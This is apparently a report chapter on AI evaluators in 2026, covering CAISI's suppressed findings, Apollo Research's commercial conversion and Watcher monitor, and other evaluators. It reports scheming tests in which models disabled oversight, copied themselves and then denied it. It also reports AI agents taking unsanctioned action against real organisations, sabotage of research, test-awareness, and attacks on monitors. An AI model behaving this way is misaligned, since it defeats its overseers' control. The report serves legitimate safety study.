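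One of the first objections came from Budd (2026), a Republican US senator, who asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd did not object to the NSA's new role, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. The DeepSeek reports were a shrewd example to choose because the administration was preoccupied with China.

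The pause was partial. On 17 July the centre released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI (2026) found that its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's roughly six-month-older GPT-5.2, and that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it was compared with. Six days later the centre and the British institute published a joint test of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

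The Kimi report is an example of what the centre can do when the government lets it publish. Moonshot had put the model online on 16 July and planned to release its weights by the 27th, so the institutes were able to test it and warn people before anyone could download it. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and CAISI (2026) reports that it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The institutes also gave Kimi 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. It never gained full control of the program, whereas the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

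The institutes acknowledged the report's limits. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so one success in ten shows little more than that Kimi K3 could attack a small, badly protected business. The American models also ran with some safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capability, so the public would find them less helpful for hacking than their scores suggest.

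NIST's public pages list three evaluations of particular models from 2026, one of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May and the two in July. All three models are Chinese, and American models appear mainly for comparison. The public had probably seen very few of the centre's 40-odd evaluations even before June, so the order took away less published information about American models than the headlines suggested. But it also removed the possibility that the centre would publish a damaging result about an American model, as it had in 2024.

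Even the reports on Chinese models became narrower. Under the administration's AI plan of July 2025, the centre was to study whether these models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". In August 2026 Khanna complained that the centre had stopped publishing these findings and asked Lutnick to give the reasons by 1 September. The main findings the centre listed for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 cover only capabilities and safeguards.

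### A testing framework that the public can't read

The administration finished the testing system at the start of August. A White House official confirmed this and said a meeting with companies would take place the next day, but gave no details of the system, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Stanciuc noted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) that developers could decline to take part, and that the announcement came weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies.

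The executive order outlines a process in which the agencies set a secret threshold for hacking ability. If a model crosses it, the NSA's director can designate the model a "covered frontier model", and the government asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the first release to selected outside partners. These "trusted partners" are firms, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model early so they can defend themselves. An earlier draft of the order reportedly asked for 90 days.

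The government may have a legitimate reason to keep the threshold secret, because it could show attackers what the government considers dangerous. The reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear, and without knowing the procedure, outsiders can't tell which companies take part, what happens when a model crosses the threshold, or whether anyone can appeal. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. In November the national cyber director's office wrote that it would not produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

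The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different objection, that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that research centres funded by the Defense Department check the evaluation standards, since they take no money from AI developers. However, the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the centres would be checking their own sponsor's work. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which would be easier to arrange and would not require revealing secrets.

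The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that the chosen agencies can do the work. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials under this administration. The NSA has plenty of people who understand hacking, but the framework covers only hacking. The centre would still be responsible for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons or tends to act against instructions, and it no longer publishes its results.

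### The third name

CAISI got its third name in the autumn of 2026, when President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes the order and the task force that followed in October. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by 30 September.

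This renaming barely changed the mandate. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the list of duties Lutnick issued in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of a few references to a NIST laboratory. The centre is still supposed to lead unclassified evaluations and make voluntary agreements with developers.

At about the same time, officials at the centre were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to a November Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The AP cited two former government officials who knew about the discussions and asked for anonymity. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

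Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. A White House official had reportedly already stopped the centre's reports in June, when its staff still answered only to NIST and the Commerce Department. The new arrangement would make such an instruction easier to give and harder for outsiders to notice, because an informal request need not leave a record.

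Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, and there is evidence for this view too. In the summer the centre had good testers, but nobody with power was obliged to listen to them. Direct access to the White House might have got its results on Mythos into the discussion sooner. Politicians ignore a purely technical office deep inside NIST, which is partly why such an office is well protected from politics.

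The president's advisers could easily take the centre's private findings more seriously while letting the public see fewer of them. That would help the government make decisions, but it would not help a hospital or a bank decide whether a model is safe to use. The public would also lose one of the few ways to check whether the government had acted sensibly on what it knew.

The British institute still publishes, although it is at least as close to the head of government and the intelligence services as the American centre is. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, as its interim director. This suggests that closeness to political leaders does not by itself stop an evaluator from publishing. The difference may be that British ministers have so far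 wanted the institute to publish.

By December the American centre was issuing some documents again. NIST lists a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things, open for comment until February 2027, and a set of practices for handling incidents during model training and testing. These may be useful to other evaluators, but they are only weak evidence that the pause has ended, because they offer guidance rather than test results for particular models.

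### Money, staff and output

The Associated Press puts the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer reports a smaller gap, with the British institute receiving almost six times as much, mostly because it includes a loan to the American centre. The centre is borrowing $10 million over two years from a federal fund for modernising technology, which brings its money for 2026 to about $15 million. On either estimate, the British institute has between $80 million and $90 million a year. It also has more than three times as many staff as the American centre.

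The American centre's output looks better in light of these figures. With perhaps a sixth of the money, it had completed over 40 evaluations by May 2026 and was supposed to cover five American developers as well as the leading Chinese ones. A government that wanted more from the centre could start by increasing its budget, though more money would not have prevented the order in June.

The British institute, AISI, has been more open. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of its tests of frontier models. In summer 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during one of its own cyber tests. Its willingness to publish something so unflattering makes its other reports easier to trust. However, AISI still chooses what to release, and a minister could stop it from publishing as quietly as Cairncross reportedly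 did.

OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that the British institute found, and none from the American centre. People in the United States were therefore learning about flaws in American models from a British government office. The American centre may have found nothing the British had missed, or it may have shared its findings privately and the companies couldn't publish them.

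### Bills to put the institutes into law

The American centre still exists on the authority of the commerce secretary, who, according to NIST, "re-established" it under its second name. The most advanced attempt to change this is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee approved in June 2026 and which would write the centre's present duties into law. Some lawmakers wanted to give the centre far more than the bill's $20 million a year, but a procedural rule barred the committee from exceeding a ceiling set by the House's budget-writers.

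The bill also orders a study of whether the centre should leave NIST. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or Defense departments, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth and a safety finding can hinder a sale. Energy has national security laboratories and already works with AI companies on supercomputing. Moving to Defense would give the centre more weapons expertise, but would probably also lead to more classified work and fewer public reports.

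A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for the centre, take it out of NIST and have it license private auditors. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice. By July its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had not introduced it, because most Democrats objected to how far it would override state laws on AI. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

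The British government had promised an AI bill, but its institute still had no direct regulatory powers in July 2026. Kyle removed bias from the institute's mandate with only an announcement, and a successor could restore it the same way.

A statute would make either body harder to abolish and might help it recruit people who want a stable job. To ensure that results stay public, Parliament or Congress would also have to add a duty to publish, with a narrow exception for information that would help an attacker, and name someone outside the executive to check how ministers used the exception. Writing the American centre's present duties into law would leave the order of June 2026 legal, because none of those duties requires the centre to publish its evaluations.

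## 2023 to 2026: Apollo Research moves from a fiscal sponsor to a public benefit corporation

Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether AI models deceive the people who oversee them. Like METR, it began as a charity's project. In January 2026 it became a company with investors, as the leaderboard Arena had done nine months earlier. It now also sells software for monitoring AI agents, including agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models it tests.

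### A project that might become a company

Marius Hobbhahn, who had helped found Epoch AI, and several colleagues announced Apollo Research on 29 May 2023. Apollo Research (2023) argued that in many of the ways AI might cause a catastrophe, a model first misleads people into thinking it does what they intend. Apollo therefore planned to test models for deception. It also planned to study their inner workings (interpretability), because it expected capable models to fool any test that looked only at behaviour.

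Much of its testing since then has been for "scheming", which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. In December 2024 Apollo published tests of six leading models, which its *Scheming research* page still features. The researchers strongly urged each model to pursue a goal and let it discover during the task that its overseers wanted something else. They then checked whether the model tried to switch off oversight, alter data or copy itself elsewhere, and whether it later denied doing so. Several models were able to scheme. Because of the urging, the result is weak evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use.

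Apollo's fiscal sponsor was Rethink Priorities, an American charity that also sponsored Epoch and charged its projects a fee. Open Philanthropy, an early supporter, later recommended a further $2,178,700, according to its *Apollo Research General Support* page. Apollo had expected to leave its sponsor within 6 to 12 months, but the move took nearly 32.

Apollo Research said in its founding announcement that it might become a public benefit corporation (PBC), depending on how much philanthropic money was available and whether it could find a product that both made money and improved safety. It suggested paid audits, red-teaming and interpretability tools. It also warned that trying to maximise profits from such work would create "obvious perverse incentives", and said that ideally philanthropists or governments would pay for everything.

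### Why Apollo wanted investors

Apollo Research announced the conversion on 20 January 2026. It said that demand for its evaluations and research was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. Apollo also argued that safety research needed to be much larger because it had fallen so far behind AI development, and that safety for frontier AI would become a big market, which Apollo wanted to help shape.

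A charity can sell services and hire as many people as it can pay, but it can't sell shares. Growing demand alone therefore doesn't explain why Apollo changed its legal form. Its case for the change depends on whether it needed more capital than donors would give, or needed it sooner.

Hobbhahn, now Apollo's chief executive, made that argument in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), a personal essay published alongside the announcement. He estimated that an organisation could spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027, and guessed that venture capital would arrive faster than grants. He used IT security, which he put at 5–10% of the IT market, as a guide to the future size of the AI safety market, but conceded that AI safety's share could be much lower if alignment turned out to be easy.

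The essay's main argument is that a company can learn about extreme risks by selling protection against ordinary ones. For example, businesses that use AI agents want to stop them from leaking private data. Hobbhahn thinks a system that monitors for such leaks could later catch a scheming model. He reasons that a well-calibrated system is easy to adapt to new kinds of failure, and that the first AI able to automate safety research will probably resemble today's models. He admits that the product is a distraction if little of what the company learns from ordinary risks applies to extreme ones.

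It is hard to judge in advance how much carries over. Most leaks and deleted files today are probably accidents, and a monitor that has learned from them might miss a scheming model's deliberate attempts to get past it. But a monitor with thousands of customers would collect data on far more real behaviour than a laboratory test could produce. Hobbhahn wrote that nobody had yet verified the idea in practice.

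### The purchase, the investors and the remaining charity

Apollo bought the intellectual property from "the non-profit entity" at a price set by an outside valuation firm. It has not published the price, the firm's name, or a list of what it bought. It also has not said who approved the sale for the charity, which matters as much as the valuation under American tax law. The seller was probably Rethink Priorities, since it was Apollo's sponsor. If so, the charity had managers with no stake in the new company who could approve the sale, which would make it easier to defend.

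The venture firm 50Y led the seed round. The other investors were Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, Common Metal, SAIF, Ocean Investment, Progress Fund, Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas and Bryan Johnson. Apollo said the round was oversubscribed but did not disclose how much it raised or what share of the company the investors received. No frontier developer is on the list, which is consistent with a rule Apollo had published eight weeks earlier against taking miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. The rule does not cover investors who own shares in those organisations.

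Philanthropy still pays for part of Apollo's governance work and some of its research. In his essay, Hobbhahn argued that most AI governance work belongs in a nonprofit, or in a small team that a larger organisation protects from pressure to make a profit. Apollo has chosen the second arrangement, and grants may help protect its governance team from that pressure.

The nonprofit's future was still undecided in January 2026. Apollo said the aim was to spend the nonprofit's remaining money in line with its mission, for example on building the field of evaluation or researching scheming. Apollo works on both, so some of the money could in principle return to the company as grants. That might be a legitimate use of charitable funds, but someone without shares in Apollo should make the decision.

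The company's structure is also only partly public. The announcement does not name the American state where the PBC is incorporated. Customers of Apollo's monitoring software sign a contract with Apollo Research AI Ltd, a company registered in England and Wales, according to Apollo Research's *Terms of Service*. English law has no public benefit corporation, so this must be a separate entity, presumably a subsidiary of the PBC. If so, the PBC's board can control it, and any protection for Apollo's mission depends on that board.

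### What the mission seats can block

Apollo's board had three seats at the time of the conversion. The third is a "mission seat", and the sixth will be one too if the board grows that large. Holders of these seats must be independent of the company and its funders, and their special mandate lets them put the mission ahead of everything else. The first holder is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

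The mandate frees a mission director from having to balance the mission against investors' interests, but it does not provide extra votes. Suppose that each director has one vote, everyone attends, and a tie defeats a motion. On a board of *n* directors, a motion fails if at least half oppose it. If *m* of the directors hold mission seats and vote together, the number of other directors they need to block a motion is

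⌈*n*/2⌉ − *m*,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

| Board size | Mission seats | Other directors needed to block a motion | Other directors needed to pass one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Kokotajlo sits on a board of three, so the other two directors can outvote him and sell the company to a developer. If one of them sides with him, he can block the sale. He would be weakest on a board of five, where he would need two allies. The sixth seat would help him considerably, because two mission directors could then force a tie with one ally. But the four ordinary directors would still win by four votes to two if they all agreed.

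Attendance can also decide a vote. If Apollo is incorporated in Delaware and has not changed the state's default rules, more than half the directors form a quorum and a majority of those present decides. If both mission directors stayed away from a board of six in protest, the other four could pass a motion by three votes to one. If the two attended and voted against it, the same motion would fail on a tie.

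Apollo has not disclosed the details that would matter most about its mission directors: who can appoint or remove them, whether they can veto a sale or a change to the company's stated public benefit, and whether they can see the contracts with developers. If ordinary shareholders can replace a mission director at will, the seat offers little protection in a serious dispute. In January Apollo said it was working on further governance mechanisms, but none of the later announcements on its *Our blog* page, up to October 2026, is about them.

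Even a director who always loses the vote can be useful. He can ask questions, put his objections in the minutes and resign publicly. A public resignation would hurt a company whose business depends on trust. This works best if the director is well known and doesn't depend on the company for a living.

### Selling monitors for the agents it tests

Apollo announced its first product, Watcher, on 17 February 2026, four weeks after the conversion. Watcher checks what an AI coding agent is about to do, blocks risky actions such as leaking a password or deleting a code repository, and keeps a record for the customer's security team. It works with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Apollo reports in *Announcing Watcher Live* that Watcher catches 93% of high-severity failures and wrongly flags under 1% of harmless actions.

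By November, Watcher was processing trillions of tokens (pieces of text) a month for "agent-building scale-ups and multinational enterprises", according to Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* page. Apollo had said in January that it would prioritize companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, which would include the developers it evaluates. It has not named any of those developers as a customer. Its standard terms let it advertise a customer's name only with written consent from that customer, so the public might not find out if a developer signed up.

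If a developer bought Watcher, Apollo would have a reason to go easy on that developer's models. But selling Watcher also gives Apollo a reason to be too harsh, because frightening findings about coding agents make a monitor easier to sell. For instance, Apollo's governance team advises organisations in high-stakes fields to treat AI models as potential insider threats, which might lead them to buy a tool like Watcher. The advice is probably sincere, since Apollo was already warning about deceptive AI in 2023, when it had nothing to sell, but readers still have to allow for its commercial interest when it issues a new warning.

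Apollo has also tested competing products. Anthropic's "auto mode" decides whether Claude Code's next action should go ahead, much as Watcher does, and OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called auto-review. Apollo published the results of a pilot attack on auto mode in July 2026 and carried out another on auto-review in September, both with the developers' permission. Because Apollo sells a rival monitor, it could learn from the weaknesses of these systems and could benefit if customers heard about them.

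A report on auto-review should disclose that its publisher sells a competing product, but there are reasons not to make too much of this conflict of interest. The two developers could check the reported weaknesses themselves, and Apollo is improving the rival product by helping OpenAI fix the ones it found. Few other teams know how to attack such systems, and many people who do probably also build them.

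Apollo's answer to such worries was a separate product team and independent research, but the separation looks partial. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a monitoring team with a research subteam and a product subteam that "feed into each other". Apollo Research's *About Apollo* page lists the chief executive under both "Leadership" and "Monitoring & Product". Apollo also markets Watcher as grounded in its safety research. A different team runs model evaluations, under a head of research who is not listed under the product, so the people who test models for scheming may have little to do with sales. But they still work for the same chief executive, and if they own shares in Apollo, they will gain from Watcher's success.

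Hobbhahn's argument for having a product is that research can learn from it, so completely separating the two would defeat the purpose. Apollo could instead separate only the evaluations from the product, for example by keeping Watcher's sales staff away from evaluation results and decisions about which findings to publish. It has not said whether it does this.

Apollo Research's rules on conflicts of interest predate its product, Watcher. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars payment that depends on an evaluation's outcome and keeps anyone with a financial interest in a developer out of that developer's evaluation. The rules do not mention selling software to a company under evaluation, or testing a competitor's software. Apollo also writes there that the evaluation field should model itself on larger, well-established industries. In one of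 these, accounting, American law bars auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit, including the design of financial information systems. Apollo could voluntarily adopt a similar rule for Watcher, or at least state in each evaluation whether the developer is a customer.

### Hobbhahn's own warnings and his readers' replies

Hobbhahn had described several ways a safety company could go wrong, which he called "getting pulled sideways". Developers might ask a seller of safety tests for tests of general ability or for training environments, which pay better. A monitoring company might find that its tools also help customers get more out of their agents, and focus on that instead. The developers might also be too small a market, so the company might end up serving other businesses with products that do little for frontier safety. He also worried about motivated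 reasoning, since someone can nearly always argue that the more profitable choice will help safety in the long run.

The last of these scenarios partly describes Apollo's course so far. It advertises Watcher to ordinary businesses and stresses ordinary failures. Whether this is a mistake depends on how much the work helps with scheming models. Apollo says it also wants its monitors to catch scheming and attempts to undermine oversight, and it has promised to publish papers and risk reports based on large-scale use. If it publishes evidence that lessons from Watcher improve the detection of deliberate deception, outsiders will be able to judge the argument better than they can now.

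Readers of the essay on the forum LessWrong raised other concerns. One, who was considering building similar monitors, asked whether the monitors would just make AI more reliable for businesses and therefore more profitable to develop. Hobbhahn replied that monitors might well make consumer applications more capable, but that this was unlikely to advance the frontier and the benefits outweighed the risk. The reader objected that good monitors would still make developing frontier models a better investment. The objection is sound, but it applies to nearly any tool that makes AI safer to use, including much of what a charity might give away.

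Another commenter thought Hobbhahn worried too much about drifting from the mission. The commenter argued that successful start-ups usually change direction at least once, so founders should build whatever sells and return to safety later with more money and staff. This could work for a company that only makes software, but it is poor advice for an evaluator, because developers and governments have to trust its findings in the meantime.

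A third asked why Apollo had bothered to become a PBC, since chief executives of ordinary companies often justify unprofitable choices as good for the long term, and investors might dislike the form. Someone from Fulcrum Research, another safety start-up, answered that no investor had seemed to care when Fulcrum raised seed money as a PBC. Apollo's oversubscribed round also suggests that investors do not mind the form, though two start-ups are not much evidence, as the person from Fulcrum acknowledged.

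Governments and developers kept working with Apollo after the conversion. Hobbhahn testified to the US Senate about misaligned AI in September 2026, and OpenAI let Apollo's evaluators work inside the company for a four-month pilot. Two of OpenAI's leaders praise Apollo on Apollo's front page. Their praise helps Apollo's sales but does little to show that Apollo is independent of OpenAI.

### Mandate and evaluations, before and after

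Apollo's stated mandate changed more than METR's did when METR left ARC. The table compares Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) with what the company wrote about itself in 2026.

| | December 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Evaluating models for risks from deceptive AI | Securing frontier AI "across development, deployment, and governance" |
| Model evaluations | A main activity, with plans to expand | Second priority, after research on how scheming arises |
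| Interpretability | A main area of research | Not among the teams in the May update |
| Governance | A small team | A team with a planned Washington office |
| Products | None announced | Watcher |

The new legal form clearly led to the product, since Apollo raised the seed money to build it. The change probably did not cause Apollo to give evaluations lower priority. Apollo's stated reason is that tests of today's models can't reveal what the next generation will do, which would be just as true for a charity. Before the conversion, Apollo had also begun to study how training affects scheming, in a joint paper with OpenAI from September 2025.

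Apollo also continued to publish evaluations at about the same rate after the conversion. It lists ten between August 2024 and December 2025, eight of OpenAI's models and two of Anthropic's. It added five between the conversion and September 2026, four for OpenAI and one for Meta.

On 5 February 2026, two weeks after becoming a company, Apollo also recorded in the list that it had declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It gave no reason in the list. One possible reason is that models increasingly recognise Apollo's tests, which makes good behaviour in them hard to interpret. An evaluator mainly concerned with pleasing a possible customer would more likely have written something reassuring. Hobbhahn's biography on the Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn* page nevertheless includes Opus 4.6 among the models whose safety reports feature Apollo's evaluations,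 which makes Apollo's record look slightly better than it is.

These counts cover only part of Apollo's work. The same biography mentions an evaluation of Claude Opus 4.5 that is missing from the list. In late 2025 Apollo Research advertised for an engineer to run evaluations "every couple of weeks" on models from major developers, but it lists only seven evaluations for that year. Some of the unlisted evaluations may have been repeated tests of early versions of the same model. If the conversion made Apollo more cautious in its private reports to developers, the public list would not show it.

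Apollo has continued to publish findings that are awkward for AI developers. In May 2025 it reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. After the conversion it found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better than previous models at sabotaging AI research, with near-perfect scores that beat the human baselines. It also found that Meta's Muse Spark showed awareness of being tested more often than any other model it had studied. In July 2026 it published evidence that developers' reinforcement learning makes models more inclined to do whatever they expect their grader to reward.

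The wording of Apollo's reassurances did change. In late 2025, Apollo judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2 were probably not capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, it said only that it had found no evidence of substantially higher risk than in the comparison models. This is a weaker claim, because models could eventually become dangerous even if each was only slightly riskier than the last. Most likely, the models had become too capable for Apollo to repeat its earlier judgment, though a developer would also find it easy to accept a comparison with its previous model.

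## 2023 to 2026: Evaluators founded by people who left laboratories, universities and governments

METR, Epoch AI, Arena and Apollo each left a host institution with staff and projects already in place. Other evaluators, including the four in the table, were founded by individuals. As far as the public record shows, none of those four took over an existing team, so their founders could choose a legal form without buying assets from a charity or negotiating an exit from a sponsor.

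| | AVERI | Transluce | Irregular | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | 501(c)(3) charity | 501(c)(3) charity | Venture-funded company | Public benefit corporation (PBC) |
| Early funding | $7.5 million in donations by January 2026 | Donations | $80 million from investors, announced in September 2025 | $7 million from investors, then $50 million |
| Stated purpose | Making outside audits of frontier AI "effective and universal" | Understanding AI systems and steering them in the public interest | Protecting the world as AI grows more capable | Understanding and designing superintelligent AI |
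| Works with | Companies, on planned pilot audits | OpenAI, without pay | OpenAI, Anthropic and governments | Customers of its software, and OpenAI |

### AVERI promotes audits without selling them

Miles Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI, where he led the policy research and "AGI readiness" teams, the latter meaning preparation for AI as capable as people. Before that he worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the US Department of Energy (IFP, *Miles Brundage*). He left OpenAI in October 2024 and co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025. He has said that nobody forces AI companies to work with outside experts and that they "kind of write their own rules" (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

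AVERI wants audits to go well beyond testing a model. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep access to non-public information. They would also examine the organisation that builds the models, because outsiders can't judge from a test of one model whether its developer will protect the next one from theft. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses this change of focus.

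Brundage and more than 30 other researchers proposed a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". Level 1 involves some outside testing with limited access, which is roughly what developers allow now. Level 4 assurance would be reliable enough for countries to base a treaty on.

Brundage told Kahn that AVERI was not interested in conducting audits itself, and that accounting and testing firms or new start-ups could do so. This slightly overstates AVERI's position, since his launch post mentions plans for pilot audits, but a few demonstrations would not make auditing its business. Not selling audits helps AVERI set standards for others, because rival auditors could otherwise reasonably suspect that its standards favoured its own methods.

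AVERI's staff helped write AEF-1, the published minimum standard for independent evaluation, which Brundage considers only a "bronze standard". He also wants a body to check the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an American nonprofit that inspects accounting firms and was created after the scandals at Enron and other companies in the early 2000s. An AI version could pay its staff more than the government does and still have the power to fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. AVERI has no such power and can apply only what Brundage calls "soft pressure".

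By January 2026 AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff and two years of operations. That comes to about $460,000 per person per year, including all other costs. One of its donors, the AI Underwriting Company, sells insurance and wants auditors to check that companies comply with its standards. The company stands to gain if audits become common, regardless of their results. Its donation gives AVERI a reason to exaggerate the need for audits, but no obvious reason to be lenient with developers.

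### Transluce widens its work as a charity

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded Transluce. It launched in October 2024, according to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt* page. Steinhardt had earlier been a research scientist at OpenAI, and Neil Chowdhury, a member of the founding team, had worked on safety there, according to MATS. The three came from different institutions, so they did not move as an existing team. Steinhardt still teaches and runs a research group at Berkeley.

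At first Transluce concentrated on interpretability. Its founders promised "open, scalable technology for understanding AI systems" in their founding letter. A reader described trying one of its tools on Llama, Meta's language model. When the reader asked how many times the letter r appears in "berry", Llama answered zero. The tool showed active neurons (small computing units in the model) associated with currency and Indian cities, perhaps because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two.

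By late 2026 Transluce was also investigating AI incidents and evaluating models for risks such as manipulation and harm to children. That November it agreed to review some of OpenAI's internal tests from inside the company, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce expanded its mandate and access without changing its legal form.

Transluce also has a product, Docent, software for analysing what AI agents do, so it differs less from Apollo than their legal forms suggest. In an appeal to donors, Transluce argued that their support lets it put the public interest first even when this conflicts with commercial incentives.

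### Irregular sells tests to developers

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023 under the name Pattern Labs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025). The Israeli company runs simulated attacks to find out what a model could do for a hacker. CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* gives examples ranging from getting past antivirus software to carrying out attacks without human help.

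OpenAI was already using the company's tests before its large funding round. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as "independent third party labs" that had helped check its models. OpenAI's description did not indicate that, at the time, METR was a charity, Apollo was a charity's sponsored project, and Pattern Labs was a commercial supplier.

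The venture firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures led the $80 million investment in Irregular across two funding rounds, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025). That was more than ten times what AVERI had raised by its launch. Irregular also had millions of dollars in annual revenue.

Irregular (2025) said that it worked "side by side" with leading developers to assess their models and define security frameworks. Globes' *Israeli AI security lab Irregular raises $80m* reports that it also helps protect those models from attack. The combination makes technical sense, because people who know how to break into a system usually know how to defend it. But a company that sells protection and helps write standards could profit from a standard that requires the kind of protection it sells. AVERI also hopes to influence standards but doesn't have this commercial interest.

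### Goodfire has a developer among its shareholders

Goodfire is a PBC in San Francisco that builds tools for looking inside AI models. Not all its founders came from AI laboratories. Dan Balsam, its chief technology officer, had been the founding engineer at RippleMatch. Goodfire raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, and its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the investment by calling interpretability research one of the best bets for making neural networks understandable and steerable.

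In November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire, along with Apollo, METR and Transluce, as an outside assessor. Goodfire's researchers are to help monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the help but thought it looked a lot like contract work. This seems right, because debugging a training run may make a model safer but doesn't give the public an independent judgement of it. Goodfire plans to publish some findings, which could partly make up for this.

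OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke with Goodfire several times in summer 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, also in The Information, reports that Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Mowshowitz relays that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable in another way.

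Goodfire's legal form would not stop its directors from accepting a later bid, but Transluce and AVERI have no shares for OpenAI to buy. A sale of Goodfire would also benefit Anthropic as a shareholder. At a price of $5 billion, each 1% of the company would be worth $50 million.

Goodfire has reasons to be both harsh and lenient towards OpenAI. Its shareholder Anthropic could gain if customers lost confidence in OpenAI's models, while OpenAI is a valuable partner and might still want to buy Goodfire. A reader can't tell whether either interest affected a particular finding, so the two don't cancel out. Confidentiality may be the more practical problem, since Goodfire, which a competitor partly owns, will have people working inside OpenAI. However, a small shareholder normally has no right to see a client's secrets, and OpenAI presumably knew about the investment, which Goodfire had announced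 publicly.

### Where people from the state institutes went

The British and American institutes are both still part of the departments that created them. The best-documented departures are those of individuals, such as David Krueger, who left the British taskforce, and Paul Christiano, who returned to running the Alignment Research Center after working at the American institute.

On 9 September 2026 Christiano also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site critical of the company, says OpenAI had agreed with California's attorney general to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. The foundation now has two such directors out of 11. The site calls this the bare minimum and suspects that OpenAI timed the appointment for publicity after an uproar about its safety practices.

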